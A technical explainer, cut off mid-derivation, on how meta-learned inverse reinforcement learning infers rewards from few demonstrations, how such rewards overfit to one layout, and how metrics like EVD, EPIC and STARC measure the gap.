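# Overfitting of Meta-Learned Reward Inference When Few Demonstrations Are Available

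## What does it mean to infer a reward from demonstrations, and what does meta-learning add?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from examples of an expert's behaviour. A reward function scores states or actions and so defines what an agent should achieve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes this function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well under it. Ng and Russell set out the IRL problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) with two uses in mind: teaching a machine a skill by example, and finding out what a natural system is optimising.

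Most IRL methods learn each new task from scratch and need many demonstrations. Meta-learning first trains the method on demonstrations of many earlier tasks, so that one or a few demonstrations of a new task may be enough. But a reward inferred from so few demonstrations can guide an agent well in the room where the expert demonstrated the task and badly in the same room with the furniture rearranged.

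### A robot in a house

Suppose a robot moves around a house whose floor plan is a grid of squares. The *state* is the square the robot is on, an *action* is a step to a neighbouring square, and the *dynamics* give the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The dynamics are deterministic if every step lands where the robot aimed, and stochastic if its wheels sometimes slip sideways. A *policy* assigns a probability to every action in every state. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, which is a sequence of states and actions, and a *demonstration* is a trajectory recorded from an expert. The *return* R(τ) of a trajectory τ is the sum of the rewards along it, often with a discount factor that makes later rewards count less.

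A person could write the robot's reward by hand, with a bonus for reaching the charging dock and a penalty for hitting a chair. This gets hard for more complex tasks. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), give the example of driving, which most adults can demonstrate even though few could write down exactly how a driver should trade one aim against another.

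Inferring a reward, rather than copying the expert's actions, can help a robot adapt when its surroundings change. A copied policy for the house amounts to a list of turns, which may steer the robot into the sofa once the sofa has moved. A reward such as "reach the dock, avoid furniture" still applies, and the robot can use it to plan a new route. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) similarly argue in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* that imitation is simple and often performs well, but that a copied policy does not carry over when the dynamics change and the task stays the same. The advantage of a reward depends on inferring the right one. If the method has inferred "prefer the left side of the corridor" from an expert who was walking round a sofa, the reward transfers no better than the list of turns.

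### The maximum entropy model

To reason from behaviour back to reward, a method needs an assumption about how the expert's reward produces the expert's behaviour. Perfect optimality is too strict, since a single clumsy step would rule out every sensible reward. The usual choice comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They treat the expert's trajectories as random draws with probability

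p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all possible trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to one. Two trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and one more unit of return makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Mistakes are possible, and costly mistakes are rare. The name refers to how Ziebart and colleagues arrive at the formula: many distributions over trajectories agree with the expert's average behaviour, and they pick the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no preference beyond what the data require.

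They built the model to predict the routes of taxi drivers, using GPS traces of about 13,000 trips by 25 drivers around Pittsburgh. After dropping unusable trips, they fitted the reward to a fifth of the rest (some 1,850 trips) and tested it on the other 7,403. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4% for a model that always picks the fastest road. The reward used only 22 hand-chosen features of a route, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. They therefore had more than eighty training trips per feature, a ratio that a handful of demonstrations cannot provide.

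Fitting the model means finding the rewards under which the demonstrations are most probable, or equivalently minimising the loss −log p(τ) = log Z − R(τ), averaged over the demonstrations. Suppose, leaving discounting aside, that the reward of one state s rises by a tiny amount. R(τ) rises by that amount times the number of visits the demonstration makes to s, and log Z rises by that amount times the number of visits the model expects. The gradient is therefore

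∂L/∂r(s) = (visits to s expected under the current reward) − (visits to s in the demonstrations)

The second term is a plain count over the recordings. The first takes more work: one asks how an agent would behave if the current reward were the true one, and how often it would then pass through s. Gradient descent subtracts a fraction of the difference from r(s). A state that the model visits more often than the expert did loses reward, a state that it visits too seldom gains reward, and the fitting stops when the counts agree. (Ziebart and colleagues write the difference with the opposite sign, because they climb the likelihood instead of descending the loss.)

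Four states are enough to do one update by hand. The robot starts in the hall, crosses either the tiles or the carpet, and stops at the dock, so only two trajectories exist. The expert crosses the tiles, once. With all rewards at zero, both trajectories have return 0 and exp(0) = 1, which makes Z = 2 and gives each trajectory a probability of one half. With a step size of 1:

| State | Expected visits | Demonstrated visits | Gradient | Reward after one step |
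|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiles | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Carpet | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Dock | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The route over the tiles now has a return of 0.5 and the route over the carpet has −0.5. Their exponentials are 1.65 and 0.61, so the model gives the expert's route a probability of 0.73. A second step raises it to 0.82. The probability never reaches 1, because with this single demonstration the counts agree only if the rewards grow without limit. In practice, a cap on the number of steps or a penalty on large rewards has to stop the process.

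The number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can list them all for a real floor plan. Ziebart and colleagues instead compute the expected visits to each state in two passes. The backward pass adds up exponentiated rewards from the end states to get the probability of each action in each state. The forward pass uses those probabilities to calculate where the robot is likely to be at each step from its starting position, then sums the visits. Both passes require known dynamics.

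The table above holds one number per state, and those numbers can't be used in another house. Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner point out in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) that a reward computed from features can transfer between scenes that share those features, and they replace hand-chosen features with a neural network. The gradient with respect to the reward is still the difference in visits, and the chain rule carries it into the network's weights. A demonstrated step on one tiled square therefore shifts the reward of every square the network treats as similar, in that house or another. The network and the data determine whether squares count as similar because they are tiled, bright, or near the top left corner.

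Gleave and Toyer (2022) show in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the formula for p(τ) is exact only for deterministic dynamics. If the formula is multiplied by the transition probabilities of a stochastic world, a large enough return can make a trajectory probable however unlikely its transitions are, and the model then describes an expert who takes risky shortcuts. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, fixes this by letting each action depend only on what the agent could know at that moment. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) builds on this later version. Both versions compare expected with demonstrated visits in the same way.

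### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

IRL is ill-posed because demonstrations do not determine a unique reward. For example, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any demonstrations, since every trajectory then has zero return and every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell identified this degeneracy as a key issue in 2000.

The maximum entropy model excludes the zero reward in the four-state example, because zero rewards give the expert's route a probability of only one half and other rewards do better. But many different rewards still fit the demonstration equally well. Adding 5 to the dock's reward raises the return of both routes by 5, since both end there. The shared factor exp(5) then cancels between exp(R(τ)) and Z, so no probability changes. The same holds for adding 5 to both the tiles and the carpet. A single trip from hall to dock gives information only about the difference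 between tiles and carpet, so after the update the dock still has a reward of zero, even though it was the robot's destination.

Some of this freedom is harmless. Gleave and Toyer note that multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes which policy is best. Other differences between rewards do change the best policy, perhaps only in states that no demonstration visited. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) characterise exactly how much ambiguity remains under each of the most common models of the expert. Their analysis starts from the expert's full policy, which endless demonstrations would reveal, so more demonstrations of the same kind cannot remove this ambiguity.

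Choosing among the rewards that fit therefore requires something besides the data. In the taxi study, the 22 features did much to narrow the choice, because the reward could depend only on road types and turns. Bayesian IRL starts from an explicit prior and assigns a probability to every reward that fits, though Gleave and Toyer report that it has worked only in fairly simple environments. Meta-learning uses earlier tasks to learn which rewards to prefer.

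### The two loops

*Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) motivates this with a household robot like the one above. The robot's errands differ, but nearly all of them require it to avoid obstacles and keep a reasonable distance from people. A method that has learned this from earlier errands has less to infer from demonstrations of a new one.

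Meta-learning does this with one procedure nested inside another. The inner loop infers the reward of a single task from K demonstrations; this step is also called adaptation. It starts from parameters θ, which are common to all tasks, and ends with a reward specific to task i, with parameters φᵢ. The outer loop runs over N earlier tasks, the meta-training tasks. For each one it measures how well the reward φᵢ explains further demonstrations that the inner loop did not use, and it changes θ to reduce the total loss:

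choose θ to minimise Σᵢ Lᵢ(φᵢ), where φᵢ = the inner loop's result from θ and K demonstrations of task i

The contents of θ depend on the method. They can be the starting weights of a reward network, as in MandRIL, the algorithm of Xu and colleagues. The inner loop then takes a few gradient steps like the one worked out above. In the method of Yu and colleagues, the inner loop uses a trained network to convert a demonstration into a short code for the task, without any gradient steps. The reward function takes that code as an extra input.

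The outer loop differs from fitting one reward to all the earlier tasks because it scores the reward after adaptation to each task. Suppose half of the earlier experts preferred tiles and half preferred carpet. The best single reward values the two equally, so it matches neither group's preference. The outer loop can favour a θ that also values them equally, but from which one demonstration is enough to adapt the reward for every floor in the house without changing the reward for other features, such as wall colour.

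Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured this difference in a 9×9 grid containing dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. Their method, which is closely related to meta-learning, fits all tasks together and pulls each task's reward towards the average across tasks. They used three rewards that differed only in the values given to gold and silver, with 1,000 demonstrations for each of two rewards and between one and 100 for the third. With two demonstrations of the third, the method led to a near-optimal policy in all five runs. IRL on that task alone needed at least 50, even in its best run. When the target was the gold-only or silver-only reward, pooling all the demonstrations into one data set never led to a policy with a positive total reward.

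The gain is large, but it was measured on a grid that never changed. Gleave and Habryka had the method learn a separate reward for every square, so the learned rewards could not have transferred to a grid with the gold in a different place, and they did not test for this.

### Demonstrations, environments and tasks

That limitation makes it necessary to keep several levels apart. Demonstrations sit inside an environment, environments inside a task, and tasks inside a distribution:

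| Level | What it fixes | What can vary within it | In the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of tasks | The general kind of errand and scene | The task | Everything a household robot might have to do |
| Task | One goal with its preferences, hence one reward | The environment | "Go to the dock and keep off the carpet" |
| Environment | One concrete scene | The demonstration | This week's arrangement of furniture |
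| Demonstration | One trajectory | Nothing | One recorded trip from hall to dock |

Ten demonstrations in one environment provide different evidence from one demonstration in each of ten environments, even though K is ten in both cases. In the single environment, the dock is always in the same corner, so "go to that corner" explains the data as well as "go to the dock".

Xu and colleagues built their tests around these levels, with held-out tasks that the outer loop never uses. In their grid navigation tests, each held-out task has an adaptation environment, where the expert gives the demonstrations, and an evaluation environment, where the same objects are in new positions and the inferred reward has to work. Terms vary between papers. Xu and colleagues call the adaptation environment the "training environment", although its task is new to the method, and Gleave and Habryka use "environment"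 for what the table labels a task.

### Overfitting and underfitting

A reward *overfits* when it works where the method fitted it but fails elsewhere. In the house example, the robot reaches the dock reliably in the adaptation environment but gets lost once the furniture has moved. The method itself can also overfit, inferring good rewards for its meta-training tasks but poor ones for held-out tasks. A reward *underfits* when it is poor everywhere, including the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations.

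Gleave and Habryka also ran into underfitting in a second experiment, with a simulated car in a valley between two hills. Reaching the flag on top of one hill earns 100 points, and reaching the flag on the other loses 100. In the harder version, the good flag's side is random in each episode. They used adversarial IRL, an approximation to the maximum entropy method that trains the reward network to tell expert behaviour from the behaviour of a policy trained alongside it. Even 100 demonstrations did not reliably produce a good solution. Their meta-learning version also failed, as they expected, because the outer loop has nothing useful to learn from when the inner loop makes no steady progress.

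Both faults produce a low score in the evaluation environment, and only the score in the adaptation environment tells them apart. Demonstrations from more varied scenes can help a reward that overfits, whereas the car needed a different learning algorithm.

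## How is the gap between training and held-out performance measured?

Papers on meta-learned rewards use "training" and "test" for several different comparisons. In a robot's test, the furniture may have moved since the demonstration, the errand may be one the robot never practised, or the setting may be a hospital with objects that none of its earlier tasks contained. A reward can work under one of these changes and fail under another, so each change needs to be measured separately.

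### Three gaps

Let ℓ(φ, e) stand for the loss of an inferred reward φ in an environment e, where lower is better. Each task i has an adaptation environment aᵢ and an evaluation environment eᵢ, and the method infers φᵢ from the demonstrations in aᵢ alone. With E for an average over tasks, the three gaps are:

New-environment gap = E[ℓ(φᵢ, eᵢ) − ℓ(φᵢ, aᵢ)] over held-out tasks

New-task gap = E[ℓ(φᵢ, eᵢ)] over held-out tasks − E[ℓ(φᵢ, eᵢ)] over meta-training tasks

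New-domain gap = E[ℓ(φᵢ, eᵢ)] over tasks with new kinds of objects or scenes − E[ℓ(φᵢ, eᵢ)] over held-out tasks from the original distribution

Only the new-environment gap compares the same inferred reward across scenes. The new-task and new-domain gaps compare averages over different sets of tasks, so they also reflect any difference in difficulty between the sets. Measuring the new-task gap requires fresh layouts for the meta-training tasks too, since otherwise it mixes a change of task with a change of environment. Xu and colleagues included the new-domain comparison in both of their test beds, the SpriteWorld grid and the simulated SUNCG houses, by adding objects or houses that were absent from meta-training.

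Within the original distribution, there are four losses to measure, and different failures produce different patterns:

| Failure | Meta-training task, adaptation environment | Meta-training task, new environment | Held-out task, adaptation environment | Held-out task, evaluation environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underfitting | High | High | High | High |
| The reward overfits whatever scene it adapts to | Low | High | Low | High |
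| The method overfits its earlier tasks and cannot fit a new one | Low | Low | High | High |
| The method overfits its earlier tasks, and adaptation to a new one fits only the demonstrated scene | Low | Low | Low | High |

Xu and colleagues plot losses only for held-out tasks. These losses can distinguish overfitting from underfitting. But a low loss in the adaptation environment and a high loss in the evaluation environment could mean either that the reward overfits every scene or that what was learned from earlier tasks does not transfer to the held-out task. Distinguishing these two explanations would require losses on the meta-training tasks.

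### Scoring the behaviour that a reward produces

The formulas above leave the loss ℓ open. For SpriteWorld, Xu and colleagues used the expected value difference (EVD), which is the amount of true reward an agent loses by acting optimally for the inferred reward:

EVD(φ, e) = V(π_R, e) − V(π_φ, e)

Here π_R is the best policy for the true reward R in environment e, π_φ is the best policy for the inferred reward, and V is the expected return under the *true* reward in both cases. An EVD of zero means the agent does as well as if it had known the true reward.

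Suppose the robot can reach its dock by a left or a right route, each four squares long. The true reward is −1 for a tiled square and −2 for a carpeted one. In the adaptation environment, the left route is tiled and the right one is carpeted, and the expert goes left. The method wrongly infers from this a reward of −1 for every square on the left and −2 for every square on the right. In the evaluation environment, the left route is carpeted and the right one is tiled, and the expert goes right.

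| | Adaptation environment | Evaluation environment |
|---|---|---|
| Best route for the inferred reward | Left | Left |
| True return of that route | −4 | −8 |
| Best possible true return | −4 | −4 |
| Expected value difference | 0 | 4 |
| Success rate (robot reaches the dock) | 100% | 100% |
| Probability of the expert's route under the inferred reward | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Loss on the expert's demonstration, −log p | 0.018 | 4.018 |

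The new-environment gap is therefore 4 in EVD, zero in success rate, and 4 in demonstration loss.

EVD did not reveal the mistake in the adaptation environment because a wrong reward can still produce the right route in one scene. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) notes that a planning-based distance between rewards has the same property, since it is zero for any two rewards with the same optimal policies under one set of dynamics. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent correctly goes to A until A becomes unreachable, and then it picks C, the worst outcome for the user.

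EVD also depends on finding the best policy for each reward. Exact planning can do this in a small grid, but larger environments require reinforcement learning, which may not find the best policy. Gleave and colleagues trained policies in a simulated maze where a point must get around a wall. In a version with the wall moved, policies trained on the true reward averaged a return of −6.59, while policies trained on a reward learned from preference comparisons averaged −5.04, also measured by the true reward. These averages would give an estimated EVD of −1.55, but the true EVD cannot be negative because no policy can beat the optimum. The error comes from policy training, and an experimenter who saw only the scores could mistake it for a property of the reward.

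Success rate, which Xu and colleagues report for the SUNCG houses, is easier to interpret and to compare between houses of different sizes. But it measures only whether the robot reaches the goal, so a robot that crosses carpets it should avoid still counts as a full success. It suits tasks where the main difficulty is reaching the goal and the route matters little.

Of these measures, only the likelihood of held-out demonstrations can be computed without knowing the true reward, so it is the natural choice for human data. To measure the new-environment gap, the held-out demonstrations must come from the evaluation environment, because the left-preferring reward would have scored extremely well on more demonstrations from the adaptation environment. The likelihood also depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying the true reward by 0.1 still leads to the right route in both layouts, so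 the EVD is zero. But the returns of the two routes become −0.4 and −0.8, so the expert's route gets a probability of only 0.60 and the loss rises from 0.018 to 0.51.

A good likelihood does not prove that the method has found the right reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses separate measures for how closely the learned policy imitates the expert and for the error in the reward's parameters. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders measures by strength. The weakest requires only that the inferred reward lead to the best action, as expected value difference (EVD) does. A stronger one compares the probabilities of all actions, and the strongest requires the reward values themselves to match.

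### Which rewards should count as equal?

Comparing the inferred reward directly with the true one avoids training a policy, but simply subtracting their values gives misleading answers. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by a thousand produces a large numerical difference without changing how it ranks policies. They also note that negating a tiny reward reverses the ranking, even though the numerical difference is small. A useful distance therefore has to ignore differences that never affect behaviour.

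Positive scaling is one such difference, since it multiplies every return by the same factor. Another is *potential shaping*, which assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and changes the reward for a step from s to s′ into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. If Φ is higher near the dock, the robot collects a bonus for every step towards it and pays the bonus back when it turns round. Over a whole trajectory the intermediate terms cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. The first part shrinks to zero as T grows, and the second depends only on where the robot started. Every trajectory from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best policy stays the same under any dynamics. Gleave and colleagues add, citing earlier work, that potential shaping is the only additive change with this guarantee. Any other can alter the optimal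 policies for some reward and some dynamics.

### EPIC and STARC

Gleave and colleagues' distance, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes potential shaping from both rewards by computing

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the experimenter samples the states S and S′ and the action A independently from chosen distributions. If shaping raises Φ(s) by 1, the first term falls by 1 and −E[R(s, A, S′)] rises by 1, so the two changes cancel. The other terms cancel the effect of Φ(s′) and any constant. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two transformed rewards over a *coverage distribution*, a chosen sample of transitions, and converts it into a distance √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones, and scaling has no effect on it.

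The EPIC distance depends heavily on which states the sample covers, so computing it only where the expert gave demonstrations can miss overfitting, just as EVD can. When a reward depends only on the square that the robot enters, the transformation just subtracts an average. In the two-route house, the true and inferred rewards are identical over the eight route squares of the adaptation environment, so ρ = 1 and the distance is 0. Over the evaluation environment, ρ = −1 and the distance is 1. If the state includes the layout and the sample covers both layouts equally, ρ = 0 and the distance is 0.71.

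Gleave and colleagues designed a misleading reward of this kind, called "Mirage", for their maze. It equals the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Policies trained on it averaged a return of about −30, compared with about −5 for policies trained on the true reward. Yet its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when the sample came from an expert's trajectories and 0.017 when it came from random movement. The distance rose to 0.397 with a mixture of the two, which often got round the wall and then strayed from the goal. Few-shot demonstrations cover an even narrower range of behavior, so they should not be used as the coverage distribution.

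With adequate coverage, EPIC gives an upper limit on the true return lost by optimising the wrong reward, and this limit holds even under untested dynamics. The limit is loose because it equals the EPIC distance multiplied by the size of the reward and by 16K/(1 − γ), where K is at least 1 and grows as coverage gets worse. When the discount factor γ is 0.99, 16K/(1 − γ) is at least 1,600.

Wide coverage causes its own problem when the reward is a neural network. EPIC pairs states at random, so it evaluates the network on impossible transitions, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) shows that the network's outputs on these transitions can reverse a ranking. In a robot-arm task with random actions as coverage, EPIC rated a preference-learned reward (0.165) closer to the true reward than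 one learned by regression (0.182), although policies trained on them earned 32.8 and 82.3 respectively. The paper's alternative, DARD, samples next states from a model of the dynamics and ranked the two correctly. DARD works poorly where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as in robotics tasks with short time steps and a smooth reward.

The STARC distances of Skalse and colleagues also use the dynamics but treat more rewards as equal. They remove potential shaping and differences that average out over the possible next states, divide each reward by its size, and measure the distance between the results. One version uses the value V(s) of a fixed policy π, which is the expected future return from state s. It replaces the reward with the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the next states S′.

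For every STARC distance, Skalse and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, the most true return that an agent could lose by switching to a policy that the other reward prefers. They measure the loss relative to the difference between the best and worst possible returns. A small STARC distance therefore guarantees a small loss, and a large distance means that some such switch would be costly. They also compared the distances with actual regret for 49,152 pairs of rewards in random 32-state worlds:

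| | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the dynamics | None | A transition model | Samples of transitions |
| Proven bound on regret | Upper, relative to the size of the reward | None | Upper and lower, relative to the range of returns |
| Correlation with regret | 0.778 | 0.782 | 0.856 |

In larger environments, STARC distances have to be estimated, and their absolute values are unreliable. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, whose actual distance is zero, and 1.71 between opposite rewards. The estimates still put the rewards in the right order, so researchers can use them to rank methods but not to establish that an inferred reward is close to the true one.

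In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) argue that EPIC and DARD both become inaccurate when the sample misses most transitions. For example, a 10×10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but a robot moving one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. They propose a variant with extra averaging terms for this case. All these distances also need a true reward for comparison, which limits them mainly to simulations and benchmarks. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that researchers can use them there to evaluate a reward without training a policy.

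### A small distance under other dynamics

STARC achieves its lower bound by fixing the dynamics, so a distance of zero in one environment does not guarantee good behaviour in another. Suppose a robot stepping across a wet floor moves forward 90% of the time and lands on the rug otherwise. One reward function gives 1 for either outcome, while a second gives 0 for moving forward and 10 for landing on the rug. Both average 1 per step, so every policy has the same expected return under both, and their STARC distance is zero. If the floor dries and the robot always moves forward, the step gives a reward of 1 under the first function and 0 under the second.

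*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows in general that if the data cannot distinguish rewards with the same average over next states, and the dynamics change in enough states, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained in the new environment. Skalse and Abate accordingly restrict their own positive result to the dynamics and discount factor of the training environment. Under those conditions, IRL on unlimited data from a correctly modelled maximum-entropy expert reaches a STARC distance of zero.

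*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) proves that a reward learned from at least two experts with sufficiently different dynamics can transfer to arbitrary dynamics. It also proves that a reward learned from one expert can, under suitable conditions, transfer to small local changes in dynamics. Skalse and colleagues recommend computing STARC with the dynamics of the evaluation environment, which means repeating the calculation for each environment of interest.

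EPIC avoids fixing the dynamics but gives only a lower bound. Gleave and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two rewards on a 3×3 grid that lead to the same optimal policy when the agent always moves where it intends. If the agent can slip, one of the rewards makes it take a detour to avoid a cliff. A test without slipping would find no difference between the two rewards, but their EPIC distance is 0.27.

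Several IRL algorithms examined in *Reward Compatibility* (2025) are theoretically guaranteed to find a reward close to the expert's only if one already knows which of the many rewards that fit the behaviour is the true one. Otherwise, they cannot output a single reward that is sure to be close.

### A sound protocol

Each measure misses some errors, so the design of the test matters as much as the choice of loss. Every held-out task needs evaluation layouts that the method has never used, preferably several. Xu and colleagues generated one per task in SpriteWorld. In the two-route house, a random layout leaves the tiles on the left with probability 1/2, so the left-preferring reward passes a single-layout test with probability 1/2 and a test of five independent layouts with probability 1/32. Averaging over many tasks also reduces the effect of luck, but several layouts per task show which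 rewards are wrong.

Start positions should also vary. Xu and colleagues adapted their SUNCG tests from earlier work in which the agent always began in the same place. They noticed that a method could solve that task by memorising the demonstrations, so they added a random walk at the beginning of each episode.

Reports should include performance in the adaptation environment, measured with a newly optimised policy. This is necessary for adversarial IRL because the policy trained alongside a reward can score much better than a new policy trained on the finished reward. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, the policy trained alongside one adversarial IRL reward scored −5.43, close to the −5.19 of policies trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the finished reward averaged −27.3 in the same maze. If a report used the first figure for the adaptation environment and trained a new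 policy for the new environment, it would show a large gap that the change of environment did not cause.

A control without demonstrations tests the reward before the method adapts it. If this initial reward scores as well as the adapted one, the demonstrations contributed nothing, and the method has learned only what its tasks have in common. Xu and colleagues ran this control in SUNCG. A related check is to give the method demonstrations from the wrong task, which tests whether it uses their content.

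A from-scratch baseline uses the same network and demonstrations as the meta-learner but starts from random weights. Meta-learning that scores below this baseline shows negative transfer. The baseline also helps correct for differences in difficulty between sets of tasks. In Xu and colleagues' tests, from-scratch IRL succeeded more often in the unseen houses than in the familiar ones, on both types of errand. Since it had no training on earlier tasks, the unseen set must have been easier for it. A small or negative new-domain gap for a meta-learner on these houses is therefore weak evidence of robustness. The change in its lead over the baseline from familiar to unseen houses is more informative.

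Finally, the uncertainty has to cover tasks as well as random seeds. With M held-out tasks and S training seeds, the variance of an average score is roughly

σ²_task / M + σ²_seed / S

where σ²_task is the variance between tasks and σ²_seed the variance between training runs. More seeds reduce only the second term. With 32 held-out tasks, as in SpriteWorld, a success rate of 80% would have a 95% interval of about ±14 percentage points from the choice of tasks alone. Xu and colleagues' table of SUNCG success rates averages three seeds and gives no intervals. Running every method on the same tasks and layouts, then computing the interval for the difference on each task, removes the variation in difficulty that the methods share and makes a real difference between them easier to detect.

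## How do meta-learning methods turn a few demonstrations into a reward?

Methods that infer a reward from a few demonstrations differ in where they store what they learn about the new task. Gradient-based methods adjust the weights of the reward network, while conditioning methods give the network an extra input, either the demonstrations themselves or a short code computed from them.

### MandRIL: adaptation by gradient

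MandRIL (Meta Reward and Intention Learning), the algorithm of Xu and colleagues, combines the maximum entropy model with model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which searches for starting weights that can be adapted to a new task in a few gradient steps. In SpriteWorld, the reward network is a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image. It takes an 80×80-pixel image and outputs one reward for each square of a 20×20 grid. The layer sizes imply roughly 680,000 weights, compared with 22 in the taxi study.

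One round of meta-training has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of meta-training tasks and K demonstrations for each.
2. For each task, subtract the expert's visits to every square from the visits expected under the current reward.
3. Pass the difference back through the network to get the gradient of the loss, and take a step of size α from the common weights θ to task-specific weights φ = θ − α∇L_train(θ).
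4. Draw other demonstrations of the same task and calculate the loss L_test(φ) of the adapted reward on them.
5. Change θ to reduce the sum of these test losses over the batch.

The expected visits in steps 2 and 4 come from the two-pass planning procedure of Ziebart and colleagues, so MandRIL needs known dynamics and a state space small enough to plan in. For a new task, MandRIL runs only the inner part, which counts the visits in the demonstrations, compares them with the expected visits, and takes a step to update the reward.

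Step 5 is harder than ordinary training because θ affects the test loss only through the inner step. By the chain rule,

∇_θ L_test(φ) = (I − αH) ∇_φ L_test(φ)

where I is the identity matrix and H contains the second derivatives of L_train at θ. Leaving out H would mean moving θ in whichever direction improves the adapted reward, as if the inner step stayed the same. But the inner step depends on θ too.

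In the four-state house from the first section, one step from zero set the reward to +0.5 for the tiles and −0.5 for the carpet. If the tiles' reward had instead started slightly higher than the carpet's, by δ, the model would already have predicted the expert's route a little more often. The inner step would then have been smaller, and the adapted rewards would have differed by only δ/2 more than before. The factor I − αH accounts for this by halving the gradient.

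Xu and colleagues derive H as the sum of two terms. The first is the difference in visits multiplied by the second derivatives of the reward with respect to the weights. It describes how changing one weight alters the influence of the others, and it is zero when the reward is linear in its weights or when the visits already agree. The second term contains the covariance of visits between squares, taken over the trajectories that the current reward makes likely. In the four-state house, the tiles and the carpet have a covariance of −0.25 because a robot that crosses one misses the other. Every trajectory visits the dock exactly once, so its covariance with the tiles is zero. Raising the reward for the tiles therefore reduces visits to the carpet and doesn't change visits to the dock.

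### Which scenes does the outer loop test?

The outer loop can only train the kind of generalisation that the demonstrations in step 4 test. A reward that has memorised the layout of the step 1 demonstrations passes if the step 4 demonstrations share that layout. It fails when they come from a new layout, and the outer loop then adjusts θ in response.

The two-route house, where the expert took the tiled route on the left, makes the difference concrete. Suppose the network bases its reward on two features, the type of floor and the side of the house. Each feature has a weight, which starts at 0, and a gain that multiplies the weight, which starts at 1. To keep the numbers small, let each feature shift the difference in return between the two routes by plus or minus its gain times its weight. One inner step of size 1 raises both weights to 0.5, because the demonstration supports both explanations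 equally. The gains stay at 1 in this step because a gain has no effect while its weight is zero. An outer step of size 0.5 then changes the gains:

| | Outer demonstration from the same layout | Outer demonstration from a layout with the tiles on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's route | Left | Right |
| Probability of that route under the adapted reward | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Gain for floor type after the outer step | 1.13 | 1.25 |
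| Gain for side of the house after the outer step | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| Probability of the tiled route in a new layout, after adapting again from the changed gains | 0.50 | 0.62 |

If other experts prefer carpet, their updates to the starting weights cancel those from experts who prefer tile, but both groups' updates to the gains add up. After many rounds with a new layout each time, a single demonstration will mostly change the reward for floor type. If the layout is always the same, the method gets faster at fitting the demonstration but still performs at chance when the house is rearranged.

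MandRIL's published algorithm draws both sets of demonstrations from the same task, but the paper does not specify whether the layout changes between them. To save computation, Xu and colleagues created 1,000 meta-training tasks and stored the expert's optimal policy and visits for each. An optimal policy in a grid is specific to one arrangement of objects, so each task seems to have a single layout.

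There is also a doubt about the stored visits. Xu and colleagues note that when the true reward is available during meta-training, one can calculate the expert's visits exactly instead of counting them in demonstrations. In a single layout with a fixed starting square, these exact visits would be the same in steps 2 and 4, so the outer loss would have the same target as the inner loss.

MandRIL nevertheless lost little performance when the objects moved. If each task had only one layout, this robustness may have come from the convolutional network, which cannot easily memorise coordinates. Overlap between tasks may also have helped. Each task used three sprites from a pool of 100, so each sprite appeared in about 30 of the 1,000 tasks. The shared weights θ were therefore fitted to many positions of the same sprite, even if no single task varied them.

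### A few gradient steps as a prior

Xu and colleagues describe the starting weights, θ, as a prior over what experts want, because a few small steps cannot move the weights far from θ and so favour rewards near it. They relate this to Bayesian inference with a Gaussian prior centred on θ, following earlier work by Grant and colleagues on MAML.

A single weight is enough to see why. Let φ* be the value that fits the demonstrations best, and let the loss be the quadratic ½h(φ − φ*)², where h is its curvature. After k steps of size α from θ, the weight is

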